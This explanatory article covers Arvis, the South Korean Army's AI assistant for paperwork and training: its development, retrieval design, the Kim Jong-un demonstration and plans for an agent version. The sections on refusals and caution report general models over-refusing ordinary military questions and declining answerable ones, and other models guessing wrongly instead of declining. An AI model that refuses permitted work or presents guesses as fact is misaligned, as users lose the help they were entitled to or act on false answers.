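# Arvis, the South Korean Army's AI assistant for paperwork and training

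## What Arvis is and why the Army built it

Arvis is a generative AI assistant, a program that writes answers to questions in ordinary language. The South Korean Army developed it for its own use, to cut paperwork and support training. The Army first demonstrated it to journalists on 28 October 2026 at the 9th Infantry Division in Goyang, a city on the north-western edge of Seoul.

Hwang (2026), who covered the visit for The Korea Herald in *Can't answer it all, but South Korean Army AI cuts paperwork*, warned that the answers may at first seem "underwhelming compared with commercial AI". For example, when asked where North Korean leader Kim Jong-un was, Arvis replied only that it had no access to that information. An Army official also demonstrated on-device AI, which runs on the phone or terminal without connecting to a server. The device looked like a smartphone and hung on the chest of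 a mannequin in uniform.

### From Arvis 1.0 to Arvis 2.0

The Army developed Arvis in August 2025 and put it into service in 2026. Journalists in Goyang saw Arvis 1.0, a chatbot that retrieves information. Six weeks later, Hwang (2026), in *Korean Army's AI ambitions hit a GPU bottleneck*, reported that the Army planned to roll out an upgrade, Arvis 2.0, on 10 December 2026. The Army intends the new version to carry out administrative tasks as well as find information.

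Arvis went from development to a second version in sixteen months, which is quick by the standards of military purchasing. Shim Seung-bae, who heads the defence and security subcommittee of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, complained in November 2026 that even the arms procurement agency's fast-track research programme takes at least five years (김, 2026, *심승배 국가AI전략위 국방안보분과장 "독파모, 군에서도 쓰게 해야"*, ZDNet Korea). The comparison is loose, because that programme serves weapons development and an office assistant needs far less testing before soldiers can use it. Still, a tool that the Army builds itself can reach users without a long contract process, and a model that waited five years for approval would be badly out of date by the time it was approved.

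It is unclear which office inside the Army built Arvis, what the name stands for, and how many people can use it. The Army Artificial Intelligence Center would be an obvious candidate for the builder. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NC AI Partners with Army to Accelerate 'Defense AI Innovation'*, the Center signed an agreement with the company NC AI on 30 October 2025 to share knowledge, exchange specialists and develop prototypes together. But the article does not mention Arvis, and the agreement came two months after the Army developed the system, so it shows only that the Army had an organisation with the right sort of expertise.

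### The terms that matter for a military assistant

A generative AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes its answers one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, often only part of a word. An answer of a few paragraphs can run to several hundred tokens, and the model has to do a new set of calculations for each one. These calculations usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The number of GPUs available to an organisation therefore affects how large a model it can run and how many people can use it at the same time. Arvis 2.0 is to run on 16 GPUs.

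A civilian office can avoid buying such chips by paying for a commercial service over the internet, but armed forces often cannot. Much of their work takes place on closed networks, which are military computer networks kept separate from the public internet. A soldier using one cannot reach a model in a company's data centre, so the model has to be installed and run inside the network.

South Korean forces have already done this elsewhere. 김 (2026), in *"국방 AI, 이제 장병 손으로"…현장 운용이 성패 가른다*, described a system that the company MakinaRocks installed on the closed network of a navy ship. Sailors can ask it how to operate the ship's gun and see the relevant pictures and source documents. Previously, they had to search through translated manuals for foreign equipment. MakinaRocks also worked on the security check that new open-source models go through before they enter a closed network at a defence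 research centre, and cut the time it takes from four days to less than an hour.

The Defence Ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, has taken an approach closer to the Army's. In a summary of its work in 2025, it described a chatbot for military finance work that it developed with GPUs it already owned and a small open-source language model. It reported 90 percent accuracy in tests and set a target of 95 percent. Neither example shows how the Army built Arvis, but together they suggest that building an assistant in-house with a modest number of chips is an ordinary choice for a South Korean military office.

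The Army also uses outside companies. It has turned to the language-technology company Flitto, working with ESTsoft and Wisenut, for a service to handle complaints and enquiries from soldiers and the public. 김 (2026) reported in *플리토, 육군에 AI 민원상담 구축…장병·국민 문의 24시간 대응* that the service will run around the clock on a closed network. Since outside companies can also deliver software for closed networks, security alone does not explain why the Army developed Arvis in-house.

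### Fewer soldiers and the burden of paperwork

The Army says it has a shrinking pool of officers and noncommissioned officers (the sergeants and similar ranks who lead small units and run much of their daily training), and that it built Arvis to shift their time from administration to combat training. Hwang gives this as the purpose of the Army's turn to AI.

A wider personnel shortage lies behind this. South Korea relies on conscription, and falling birth rates have reduced the number of young men it can call up. *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) reported in April that the Army Logistics Command had commissioned a study of AI and robots for maintenance, supply, transport, ammunition handling and medical services. The command called robots "a key means of addressing personnel shortages caused by declining birth rates". Another Army command was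 studying how to combine crewed and uncrewed systems in units that defend the rear.

The Defence Ministry has made the same argument. At a conference on 29 August 2025, the month in which the Army developed Arvis, Vice Minister Lee Doohee spoke of a shortage of military manpower and called defence AI a "last golden opportunity" to overcome it. The Army's director of policy attended. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*, the ministry planned to use AI first to make administration more efficient and only later to support policy decisions. Arvis fits that order, although the newspaper's account does not link it to the conference.

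Lee gave no figure for the shortage, and the Logistics Command gave no troop count, so the size of the decline is unclear from these statements. In April 2026 the Army announced a plan to train "500,000 drone warriors", which The Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles* linked to falling troop numbers. The phrase is a slogan for teaching every soldier to fly a drone and should not be taken as a measure of the Army's present strength.

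A smaller force feels the burden of paperwork more partly because much of a unit's administration does not shrink with its headcount. A company with fewer sergeants still has to account for its weapons, report on its vehicles and plan its leave. According to Kim (2026), in *From Box Packing to Transport, Robots Are Taking Over*, the Army manages firearms and ammunition with physical keys and manual records, which someone has to keep however many soldiers the unit has. The Army now wants to replace this system with digital authentication.

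A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an assistant could help with this. Suppose ten leaders in a unit each work 40 hours a week and split 100 hours of paperwork equally. Each spends 10 hours on it, and the unit has 300 hours left for training and other duties. If two leaders leave and the paperwork stays the same, each of the remaining eight spends 12.5 hours on it, and the unit has 220 hours left. Software that removed 20 hours of paperwork would return each leader to 10 hours, but the unit would still have only 240 hours for everything else. To recover the full 300, the software would have to remove 80 of the 100 hours.

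So an assistant can plausibly save time for the leaders who remain, but making up for the missing ones would be much harder. As Hwang reports it, the Army claims only the more modest benefit of more time for combat training. Testing even that claim would require counting the hours that officers and noncommissioned officers spend on paperwork before and after they start using Arvis.

Foreign militaries' use of AI adds to the pressure. The United States has added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to a military platform open to about three million service members and civilian staff, as 김 reported in September 2026, and Chinese military bodies have worked with models such as DeepSeek. South Korean companies and academics want their own forces to move faster. Kim Min-sung, who runs the defence and public-sector business at MakinaRocks, argued that the military should deploy a system at 70 percent performance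 and improve it in use, because security restrictions make it hard to gather enough data to reach 95 percent before deployment.

Kim's company sells such systems. The advice also suits some tasks better than others. A clerk can check a draft memo that is only partly right. A wrong answer about a leave entitlement or a safety rule does more damage, particularly if the soldier who asked can't easily spot the mistake. Han Bohyung, a professor at Seoul National University, suggested in the same article that the military fully automate some functions and leave final decisions to people.

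### The plan to turn every unit into a smart unit by 2034

Arvis is also part of a larger reorganisation. The Army plans to turn all of its units into smart units by 2034. By this it means units that reorganise their administration, training and operations around AI and connected devices. It reported the plan to the National Assembly's defence committee on 19 October 2026, nine days before the press demonstration, during the annual audit at Army headquarters in Gyeryong.

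The most detailed account is 이's (2026) Financial News report, *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대*. The Army wants to link its separate information systems so that units can share data and act on it. It also plans a single smartphone-style terminal called "Tactical Edition", on which a soldier could do administrative work, fly a drone and process targets. Other software would let units manage buildings and equipment at remote posts from a distance. The Army also intends to develop AI agents (systems that can act in other software as well as reply in text) to analyse how a unit is running, spot signs of trouble and help prevent accidents.

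오 (2026) wrote in *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 'AI 스마트부대' 전환* that the terminal's administrative work would include personnel and logistics matters. The Defence Ministry is backing similar hardware. Kim (2026) wrote in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* that Samsung SDS, an IT company, leads the development of "tactical phones" under Defense AX, a ministry initiative to bring civilian AI technology into the military.

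The Army plans to set up pilot systems in 2027 at one corps-level unit, one general outpost and one guard post. The last two are small positions near the border with North Korea, where distance makes remote management most useful. The Army also plans to begin a phased expansion that year and finish it in 2034. If the dates in 이's account are right, the Army will have little time to learn from the pilots before the expansion begins.

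The 9th Infantry Division has been a testbed for this plan since its early stages. The Army told the committee that it had completed trials at the division and elsewhere by 2024, and that the new pilots would build on them. In August 2026, Kim reported that the division was one of three units due to try the "Keyless Army" project that year. The project lets soldiers open weapons and ammunition stores with a mobile device and a biometric check instead of a key. The Army intends to extend it to all units by 2034, which is also the deadline for the smart units.

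The division's years of practice in trying out new equipment make it a sensible place to find faults, but its soldiers probably have more technical support and more experience with digital tools than soldiers in an ordinary unit. A successful demonstration in Goyang in October would therefore not guarantee that Arvis would work well at a guard post.

On 2 September 2026 the Defence Ministry published a plan to develop a defence model from a general-purpose South Korean one, first for administration and then for the battlefield. 김 put the ministry's AI budget at about 90 billion won in 2026, rising to more than 200 billion won in 2027. In November Shim proposed that soldiers get their own AI service, on the military's internal network, in the first half of 2027. 김's report of the proposal does not mention Arvis, so it is unclear whether the service would replace Arvis, supply it with a better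 model or run alongside it.

### Systems for military decisions

Arvis helps with paperwork and training, whereas several other South Korean projects aim to help commanders make decisions in combat. The Defence Ministry developed GeDAI (Generative Defense AI) from public data, without classified documents. Jung (2025), in *Defence Ministry to test out generative AI in South Korea-US military drill*, reported that the ministry planned to try it in the March 2025 Freedom Shield exercise with the United States, to learn how it might fit into the allies' joint command and control, the system through which commanders receive information and direct their forces. A much larger project, which the ministry put out to tender in 2026, would build language models specifically for command and control. 강 (2026), in *'국방 특화 LLM' 사업 승자는…LIG·삼성SDS 컨소 vs 한화·네이버클라우드 컨소 격돌*, gave its budget as 24.2 billion won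 and its term as September 2026 to February 2030. Its models are to combine text, images, video, sound and radar data, assess threats, propose responses and recommend which weapons to assign. Groups led by LIG and Hanwha competed for the contract. The Army also has its own battlefield project, which The Korea Herald's *Army moves to develop AI agent for battlefield decision support* described as a system to analyse battlefield data and provide operational recommendations. Errors in a threat assessment can lead to deaths, a far more serious consequence than the time lost to an error in a leave form. Success with paperwork would therefore be very little evidence that a language model is fit to advise a commander.

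## How Arvis answers a question, and why it would not locate Kim Jong-un

Arvis 1.0 works by retrieval, as Hwang reported, but the Army has not disclosed which language model it uses, which documents it searches or how the search works. Retrieval is a common technique, and its usual design explains how an assistant could find a rule about leave but be unable to say where Kim Jong-un is.

### How a retrieval system finds an answer

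A language model without retrieval answers from its training data. That data probably doesn't include an army's internal regulations, and it can't include rule changes made since the model was trained. A retrieval system fills these gaps by searching a store of documents for relevant passages and giving them to the model along with the question.

Moon, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *거대언어모델(LLM)의 국방분야 적용모델 연구* that the South Korean armed forces build systems of this kind from open-source models on their own closed networks. They listed six steps: extract the text from documents, split it into passages, convert the passages into numbers, store the numbers, search them, and generate an answer. They did not build a system, and their paper came out a year before the Army developed Arvis, so it is a guide only to the method.

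To prepare the files, software extracts their text and splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words each. The length of the passages affects the answers, because a long passage may cover several rules, which makes it harder to match with a question about one of them. Cutting the text into short passages may separate a rule from its exception. A soldier could then read about a ten-day entitlement without seeing the next sentence, which gives new recruits fewer days.

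An embedding model, usually much smaller than the one that writes the answers, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train embedding models on related texts, so that two passages on the same subject get similar vectors even if they use different words. The system can therefore match a question about "time off" to a regulation that uses only the word "leave". It computes the passage vectors once and stores them. When someone asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.

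The system now has to find the passages closest to the question. Many systems measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector, *d* is the passage's vector, and *i* counts the positions in each vector. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it keeps a passage from scoring higher just because its numbers are larger. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

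The system gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, often about five. It usually adds an instruction to answer only from those passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer. The model then writes its reply.

### A leave question and the Kim question

Each vector in this example has three invented numbers, which stand loosely for leave, transport and North Korea. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one has a clear meaning.

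A soldier asks how many days of leave carry over to next year, and the embedding model turns the question into (4, 1, 0). The store contains a passage from the leave regulations with the vector (5, 0, 1). The top of the fraction is 4×5 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 20. The vectors' lengths are √17, or about 4.12, and √26, or about 5.10. Dividing 20 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 0.95. The question about Kim's whereabouts becomes (0, 1, 4), and its similarity to the leave passage is only 0.19.

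| Passage in the store (invented) | Vector | Score for the leave question | Score for the Kim question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave regulations | (5, 0, 1) | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Vehicle inspection | (1, 5, 0) | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Travel expenses | (2, 4, 1) | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Suppose the system discards every passage that scores below 0.70. One passage remains for the leave question, and the model writes its answer from that. No passages remain for the Kim question, so the system replies that it has no information.

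The cut-off is a design choice. A search for the closest passages always returns something, however distant, so without a cut-off the system would give the model the passage on travel expenses as the best match for the Kim question. The model would then have to identify the passage as useless. It might fail, and answer from memory or make something up.

A cut-off also fails when a passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer. If the store included a training text on the North Korean leadership with the vector (1, 1, 4), the text would score 0.97 for the Kim question but would not give his current location. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same subject, so only the model, by reading the passage, can determine whether it answers the question.

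Even with these weaknesses, retrieval suits an army. An office can update the system by replacing a document, without retraining the model, and the system can show the passage it relied on. Moon and colleagues stressed that military decision-makers need to see the grounds for a result before they can trust it. They also noted that South Korea's forces have about 600 doctrinal publications, more than anyone can learn.

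The South Korean government already uses retrieval for a similar job. In July 2026 it opened a trial of an "AI law secretary" to all civil servants, who can use it to look up statutes and precedents. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, civil servants developed it in about a month because a shared government platform already had retrieval set up for legal texts. Users treat its answers as material for review, not final legal judgments.

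None of this shows that Arvis compares vectors. It might match keywords or combine the two methods. The Army might also have trained the model further on military texts, which Moon and colleagues suggested for questions about doctrine. Further training changes the model itself, while retrieval changes only the text the model is given when it answers.

### What Arvis replied

Hwang reported that at the October demonstration, Arvis replied that it did "not have access to information" on Kim's whereabouts. It also replied that it lacked the relevant information when asked how to get to Pyongyang, the North Korean capital.

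Both replies, as Hwang reports them, refer to missing information and not to a rule, a security restriction or the rights of the person asking. The exchange probably took place in Korean and was translated into English, so small differences in wording, such as between lacking information and lacking access to it, shouldn't carry much weight.

A commercial chatbot with web search would probably have done better on the first question. It couldn't have located Kim, but it could have found the latest North Korean state media report of him appearing in public and given the date. Arvis could not do the same if it runs on a closed network.

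### Missing information, forbidden subjects and access rights

A military assistant might decline such questions for at least three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. Its documents may not contain the answer, in which case someone could add a document that does. A rule may forbid the subject, and the rule would have to change. Or the person asking may lack the clearance to see the answer and need to ask someone with more access.

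The simplest explanation for Arvis not locating Kim is that it lacked the information. Kim's location changes from day to day, and any agency that knew it would guard it closely. There would be no reason to include it in a store of documents for office work and training. In July 2026, three months before the demonstration, the Defence Ministry and a government IT agency published draft specifications for a platform that could train and run AI on data classified as military secrets. *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수* (강, 2026) reports a budget of about 21.4 billion won and a schedule of about 15 months from the signing of the contract. Since the ministry was still seeking that capability, an assistant the Army built in 2025 is unlikely to have been searching secret intelligence already.

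The Pyongyang question is harder to explain this way. Almost any language model could say roughly where Pyongyang is and that an ordinary traveller can't drive there from Seoul. If the model inside Arvis is typical, it had this information even though the documents didn't. Arvis could then have declined because its designers told it to answer only from retrieved passages. That instruction is sensible for an assistant that handles regulations, since an inaccurate rule from another army would be worse than no rule, but it also makes the system look less capable than its model is.

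If this explanation is right, Arvis should decline any question that its documents don't cover, including harmless ones such as last night's baseball scores. It should answer questions about North Korea that its documents do cover. It should also answer a question it previously declined once someone adds a document with the answer, and it should give every user the same reply.

A rule against the subject would work differently. Designers can block questions that contain certain words before any search takes place, or instruct the model to avoid certain topics. An army might do this because a made-up location for Kim, shown to reporters on an official screen, would be embarrassing, and a route to Pyongyang could sound like an invasion plan. With such a rule, Arvis should decline even easy questions about Kim, such as the year he came to power, and keep declining them after someone adds a document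 with the answer. It should still answer questions about baseball if its documents cover it.

The wording of Arvis's reply is weak evidence against a rule blocking the subject. A system with such a rule would often display a message that it can't discuss the subject. But its designers can choose any message, and a military designer might prefer a bland one that doesn't reveal which subjects are off limits.

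Clearance is the least likely of the three explanations, although a clearance restriction can produce exactly the wording that Arvis used. Many organisations use role-based access control, in which a person's job determines which records they can open. *생성형 AI와 RAG 기술을 활용한 국방군수통합정보체계(DELIIS)의 지능형 에이전트 구축 방안 연구* includes it in the design for an assistant that would work with the armed forces' logistics system. In a retrieval system, the software can remove the passages a user isn't allowed to see before it searches the rest. The model never receives those passages, so an answer that it had no information would be accurate.

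A user's lack of clearance is an unlikely reason for Arvis not to locate Kim Jong-un. If it were the reason, an officer with wider access would get a different answer, and the store would have to contain Kim's whereabouts, which is hard to believe of an assistant for paperwork. Access rights are a much more plausible reason for declining questions about, for example, another soldier's disciplinary record.

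The wording therefore favours missing information over a forbidden subject. To use rough, invented numbers, suppose a system without the information would reply this way nine times out of ten, and one barred from discussing the subject would do so three times out of ten. If someone thought the two explanations equally likely before reading the Kim reply, they should then favour missing information by three to one. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but it leaves a one in four chance of being wrong.

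The Pyongyang reply adds little to this, because a system tends to decline in similar words each time. The bigger problem is that all three explanations predict that Arvis would decline both questions. Both concern North Korea, both ask for something that an administrative store would probably lack, and Hwang mentions no second user with different rights. The explanations could also be true together, since a system can both lack a document and forbid the subject.

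The reporters could have learned much more by asking about something harmless that the documents did not cover, about something on North Korea that the documents did cover, and about Kim again from an account with higher clearance. A system that merely lacked information would decline the first question, answer the second and decline the third.

### How often general models refuse military questions

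Arvis may refuse to discuss a subject that the Army did not choose to forbid. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse requests that look dangerous, and an assistant that an army builds on such a model can refuse the same requests.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 general-purpose models and searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". Another model sorted the replies that contained one. A reply counted as a refusal if it cited safety or policy, as a deflection if it dodged the question, and as "lacks info" if it stated that the model lacked the knowledge.

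Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Even DeepSeek R1 answered only two thirds of the questions, because it deflected some and returned a few blank replies. Among models that an organisation can download and run itself, Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 48.9 percent, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B refused 64.6 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 percent. The much larger gpt-oss-120b refused 96.7 percent, so size made little difference within that family. Further training on military material did not necessarily reduce refusals either, since a military version of gpt-oss-20b made by the researchers' own company also refused 96.7 percent.

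These rates provide little evidence about ordinary office use, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, and a question about leave would rarely do so. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits from evidence that general ones are unsuitable. The questions were American, the models tested did not include the leading ones of late 2026, and another model sorted the replies. Three sorting models agreed with one another at least 98.6 percent of the time, but the researchers had not yet checked them against replies labelled by people.

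The "lacks info" figures bear most directly on Arvis. No general-purpose model gave that kind of reply to more than 0.8 percent of the veterans' questions. The researchers also tried 1,047 model-generated questions, many of them unanswerable because they left out essential details. One was about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, without saying which carrier. Even on these questions, the highest rate of "lacks info" replies was 12.4 percent, from a model that refused 75.2 percent of the questions on safety or policy grounds.

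When safety training stops a general model from answering a military question, the model usually refuses explicitly. Arvis's two replies would fall under "lacks info", which makes an inherited refusal a less likely cause. However, neither question resembles the ones in the test, and a separate message written by the Army could hide a refusal. Inherited refusals might well still be a problem for Arvis elsewhere, such as when a sergeant asks for help with a lesson on explosives or ambushes.

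### When it is better not to answer

A soldier will look elsewhere if Arvis replies that it has no answer, but may act on a wrong one. The mistake may also spread, because a sergeant who gets the wrong rule about storing ammunition can pass it on to a whole platoon as an instruction. Such mistakes are harder to catch because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

Whether an assistant should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct answer saves *b* minutes, a wrong one wastes *c* minutes, and declining neither saves nor wastes any. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile on average when

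$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a correct answer saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90 (both figures are invented), the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. If a wrong answer wastes only as much time as a correct one saves, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The threshold is higher for a safety rule than for a draft memo because a mistake about a safety rule does more harm.

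### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures how often they guess instead of declining. Its test, AA-Omniscience, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it appeared in November 2025. The models have to answer from memory, without search tools. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model can't answer correctly:

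$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{declined questions}}$$

The test also produces an overall score that penalises wrong answers but not declined ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that a test that rewards only correct answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. A multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors gives students the same incentive. On the first run of the new test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

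In autumn 2026 the leading models still differed widely in how often they hallucinated. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, so a model can recall a great many facts and still guess most of the time when it can't recall one.

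The 59 percent rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If two equally knowledgeable models each answered 3,600 of the 6,000 questions correctly, each would have 2,400 left. A model with a 59 percent rate would get 1,416 of those wrong and decline 984, while a model with a 4 percent rate would get 96 wrong and decline 2,304. About 28 percent of the first model's answers would be wrong, against fewer than 3 percent of the second's. If each correct answer saved 10 minutes and each wrong one wasted 90, the first model would lose its users 1,524 hours overall, and the second would save them 456.

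Developers can change this behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But a low rate alone is easy to achieve, since a model that declined every question would score zero. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* that month was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model with limited knowledge.

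Older, smaller models may be closer to what a military office could run on its own chips. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested several of them with questions about concepts that do not exist. Gemma 3 treated the concepts as real in 73.3 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 7.3 percent. The models made something up 33.4 percent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether it existed. A soldier who asks what a regulation says may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer than one who first asks whether the regulation exists.

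None of these rates applies directly to Arvis, because retrieval gives the model a text to work from. They become relevant when the search finds nothing, as may have happened with the Kim question. The model must then rely on what it learned in training, much as in the Artificial Analysis test, and a model that tends to guess might have named a palace in Pyongyang. Arvis declined to answer, which was right whatever the reason.

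### The cost of declining too often

Declining a question makes a system less useful when it could have answered. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models that gave correct descriptions equally often, 38.8 percent of the time, although one declined far more questions. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong in 30.0 percent of cases and declined about 31 percent, while Gemma 2 9B was wrong in 58.7 percent and declined fewer than 3 percent. But three stronger models, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined between 49 and 56 percent of all questions, which the researchers considered enough to severely limit the models' usefulness.

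The two kinds of caution are hard to separate. *PhantomBench* found that the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline relatively often on real ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested the instruction to decline when evidence is missing, which many retrieval systems rely on. On a set of 50 questions, the instruction removed every false answer from OpenAI's older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the two models also declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. The even older GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave some answers when the evidence it was given conflicted. An army assistant would face conflicting evidence whenever its store held both the old and new versions of a regulation.

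Each time Arvis unnecessarily replies "no information", a soldier has to go back to the paperwork the system is supposed to reduce. In the invented example above, the cautious model saved 456 hours. If it also declined half of the questions it could answer correctly, it would save only 156 hours. Soldiers who get too many such replies may also stop asking, and the system would then save them no time even on questions it handles well.

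A soldier can also misread the reply. "I have no information on that" may mean that no rule exists, that the rule is missing from the store, or that the search failed to find it because the question used barracks slang. A soldier who gets this reply after asking whether a piece of equipment needs a monthly inspection could wrongly conclude that it needs none.

*KGHaluBench* recommends that a model which declines to answer should also tell the user where to find reliable information. For a question about leave, Arvis could name the regulation or the personnel office. This would be an easy improvement, if Arvis doesn't already do so. Hwang's account of the two replies mentions no such referral, though it would be hard to name a suitable source for Kim Jong-un's whereabouts.

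## Paperwork, from finding a rule to completing a task

### What Arvis 1.0 does for paperwork

Hwang says Arvis 1.0 helps with paperwork by retrieving information, but it is unclear which regulations and forms it covers. A chatbot of this kind could plausibly look up how many days of leave a private is entitled to, which form a damaged vehicle requires and who has to sign it. A sergeant who asked would still have to open the right program, fill in the form and send it.

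The headline of Hwang's report on the October demonstration credits Arvis with cutting paperwork, but no one has published a measurement of the time it saves.

국방전산정보원, the Defence Ministry's computing agency, has reported such measurements for software that forecasts spending on military pay. Forecast accuracy rose from 88.11 percent in 2023 to 97.62 percent in 2025, and the money left unspent in the pay budget fell from 161.8 billion won in 2024 to 35.3 billion won in 2025. The agency credits the forecasts with that fall, although changes in recruitment could also have contributed. The Army could report similar figures for Arvis, such as the average time from a leave request to its approval, or the share of supply orders that come back for correction.

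Digitizing paperwork does not always save time. 이 and 김 report in *AI OCR과 SLM을 활용한 군 예산집행 심사체계 구축에관한 연구* that the electronic system for reviewing military spending made documents easier to manage but lengthened reviews and raised the risk of human error. They proposed using software to extract the key details from accounting documents and a small language model to compare those details with the budget guidelines. Arvis could also add work if soldiers had to read its answer, check it against the regulation and then fill in the same form as before.

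Other military assistants also concentrate on finding information. *RAG를 활용한 국방 데이터 검색 AI 구축 사례 연구* (정, 2026) describes a retrieval chatbot for defence documents that runs entirely inside a closed network. The US Army has an AI help desk for the system that manages its budget and supply chain. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) presents it as support for people trying to navigate the platform.

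The closest South Korean parallel is 장병e음, a Defence Ministry platform for soldiers that combines administrative, welfare, medical and education services from separate military systems. 김 reported in September 2026 that generative AI would let soldiers search it in ordinary language from October. At that point the platform could direct a soldier going on leave to a bus-booking site, but the soldier still had to make the booking.

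### How an assistant carries out a task

The Army plans to make Arvis 2.0 an agent, but it is unclear which tasks it will handle and which other Army systems it will connect to. Most agents built on language models share a similar design, which gives a fair idea of what the upgrade involves.

The developers give the model a list of tools. Each tool is a small program that does one thing, such as looking up a stock level or saving a draft form. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next step. It never opens a database itself, so the developers control what it can do by choosing which tools to provide.

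In this invented example, a sergeant types that 30 new soldiers will arrive on Monday and need winter gloves.

1. The model reads the request and identifies the item, the quantity and the date. The sergeant did not give any sizes, so the model asks for them.
2. It chooses a tool. The unit may already have some gloves, so it picks the tool that looks up stock.
3. The software runs the tool, which returns 12 pairs in the right sizes.
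4. The model checks this result against the request and finds that the unit is 18 pairs short. It then chooses another tool to find the ordering rules, and another to fill in a draft order for 18 pairs. It checks the item code, sizes and quantity on the draft.
5. It shows the draft to the supply officer, together with the stock figure and the relevant rule, and asks for approval. Once the officer approves, the software submits the order and the model gives the sergeant the order number.

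The model may repeat the middle steps of this loop many times, because each result can change what it should do next. If the stock tool returned an error, for example, the model would have to try again or ask the sergeant to count the gloves. Arvis 1.0 could at most have found the ordering rules, and the sergeant would have done the rest.

An agent's mistakes are also harder to contain. If a chatbot gives the wrong number of gloves, a person can still catch the mistake before ordering, but an agent that can submit orders on its own could send the wrong number to a depot before anyone saw it. Someone would then have to cancel the order or return the delivery.

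Some agents also start tasks without a request. Kim Deok-jin, who heads a South Korean IT research institute, gave the example of an agent for 장병e음 that reminds a soldier to book a bus before going on leave and, if the soldier agrees, makes the booking. The agent would need to know the soldier's leave dates and destination in advance. 김 reported that Kim Deok-jin also pointed out that an AI system that logs in to other systems to do work needs different data and permissions from one that only finds information.

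A supply order may also pass through AI software that another part of the Army is developing. Telecompaper's *Naver Cloud to develop AI-based logistics systems for Korean Army* reported that Naver Cloud and the Army Logistics Command had agreed to build and test a procurement platform that matches requirements with supplies. It is unclear whether Arvis 2.0 will connect to it. At a seminar in September 2026, Park Beom-sik of the arms maker LIG Nex1 complained that the military had split its AI projects too finely and that their different development environments made it hard for agents to work together. Park wanted a minimum set of common rules rather than a single standard for everything, 김 reported.

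### What the finance chatbot's 90 percent means

The nearest published accuracy figure is the 90 percent that the Defence Ministry's computing agency reported for its finance chatbot, 엠피스봇. Reaching the agency's target of 95 percent would halve the number of errors, so an office that asked 200 questions a day would get 10 wrong answers instead of 20.

국방전산정보원 gives no details of the test, including the number of questions, so the figure is hard to interpret. If the chatbot got 90 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy on questions of that kind could reasonably be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent. If it got 900 of 1,000 right, the range would narrow to about 88 to 92 percent.

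The result also depends on who wrote the questions and who marked the answers. Developers tend to write clear questions that they know the documents can answer, while a clerk may leave out the budget year or use the wrong name for an account. A marker might accept an answer that gives the right rule but omits an exception. The test covered a chatbot, so even a precise figure would not show whether the same model could choose the right tool or copy an amount into the correct box.

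### A simulated agent for military logistics

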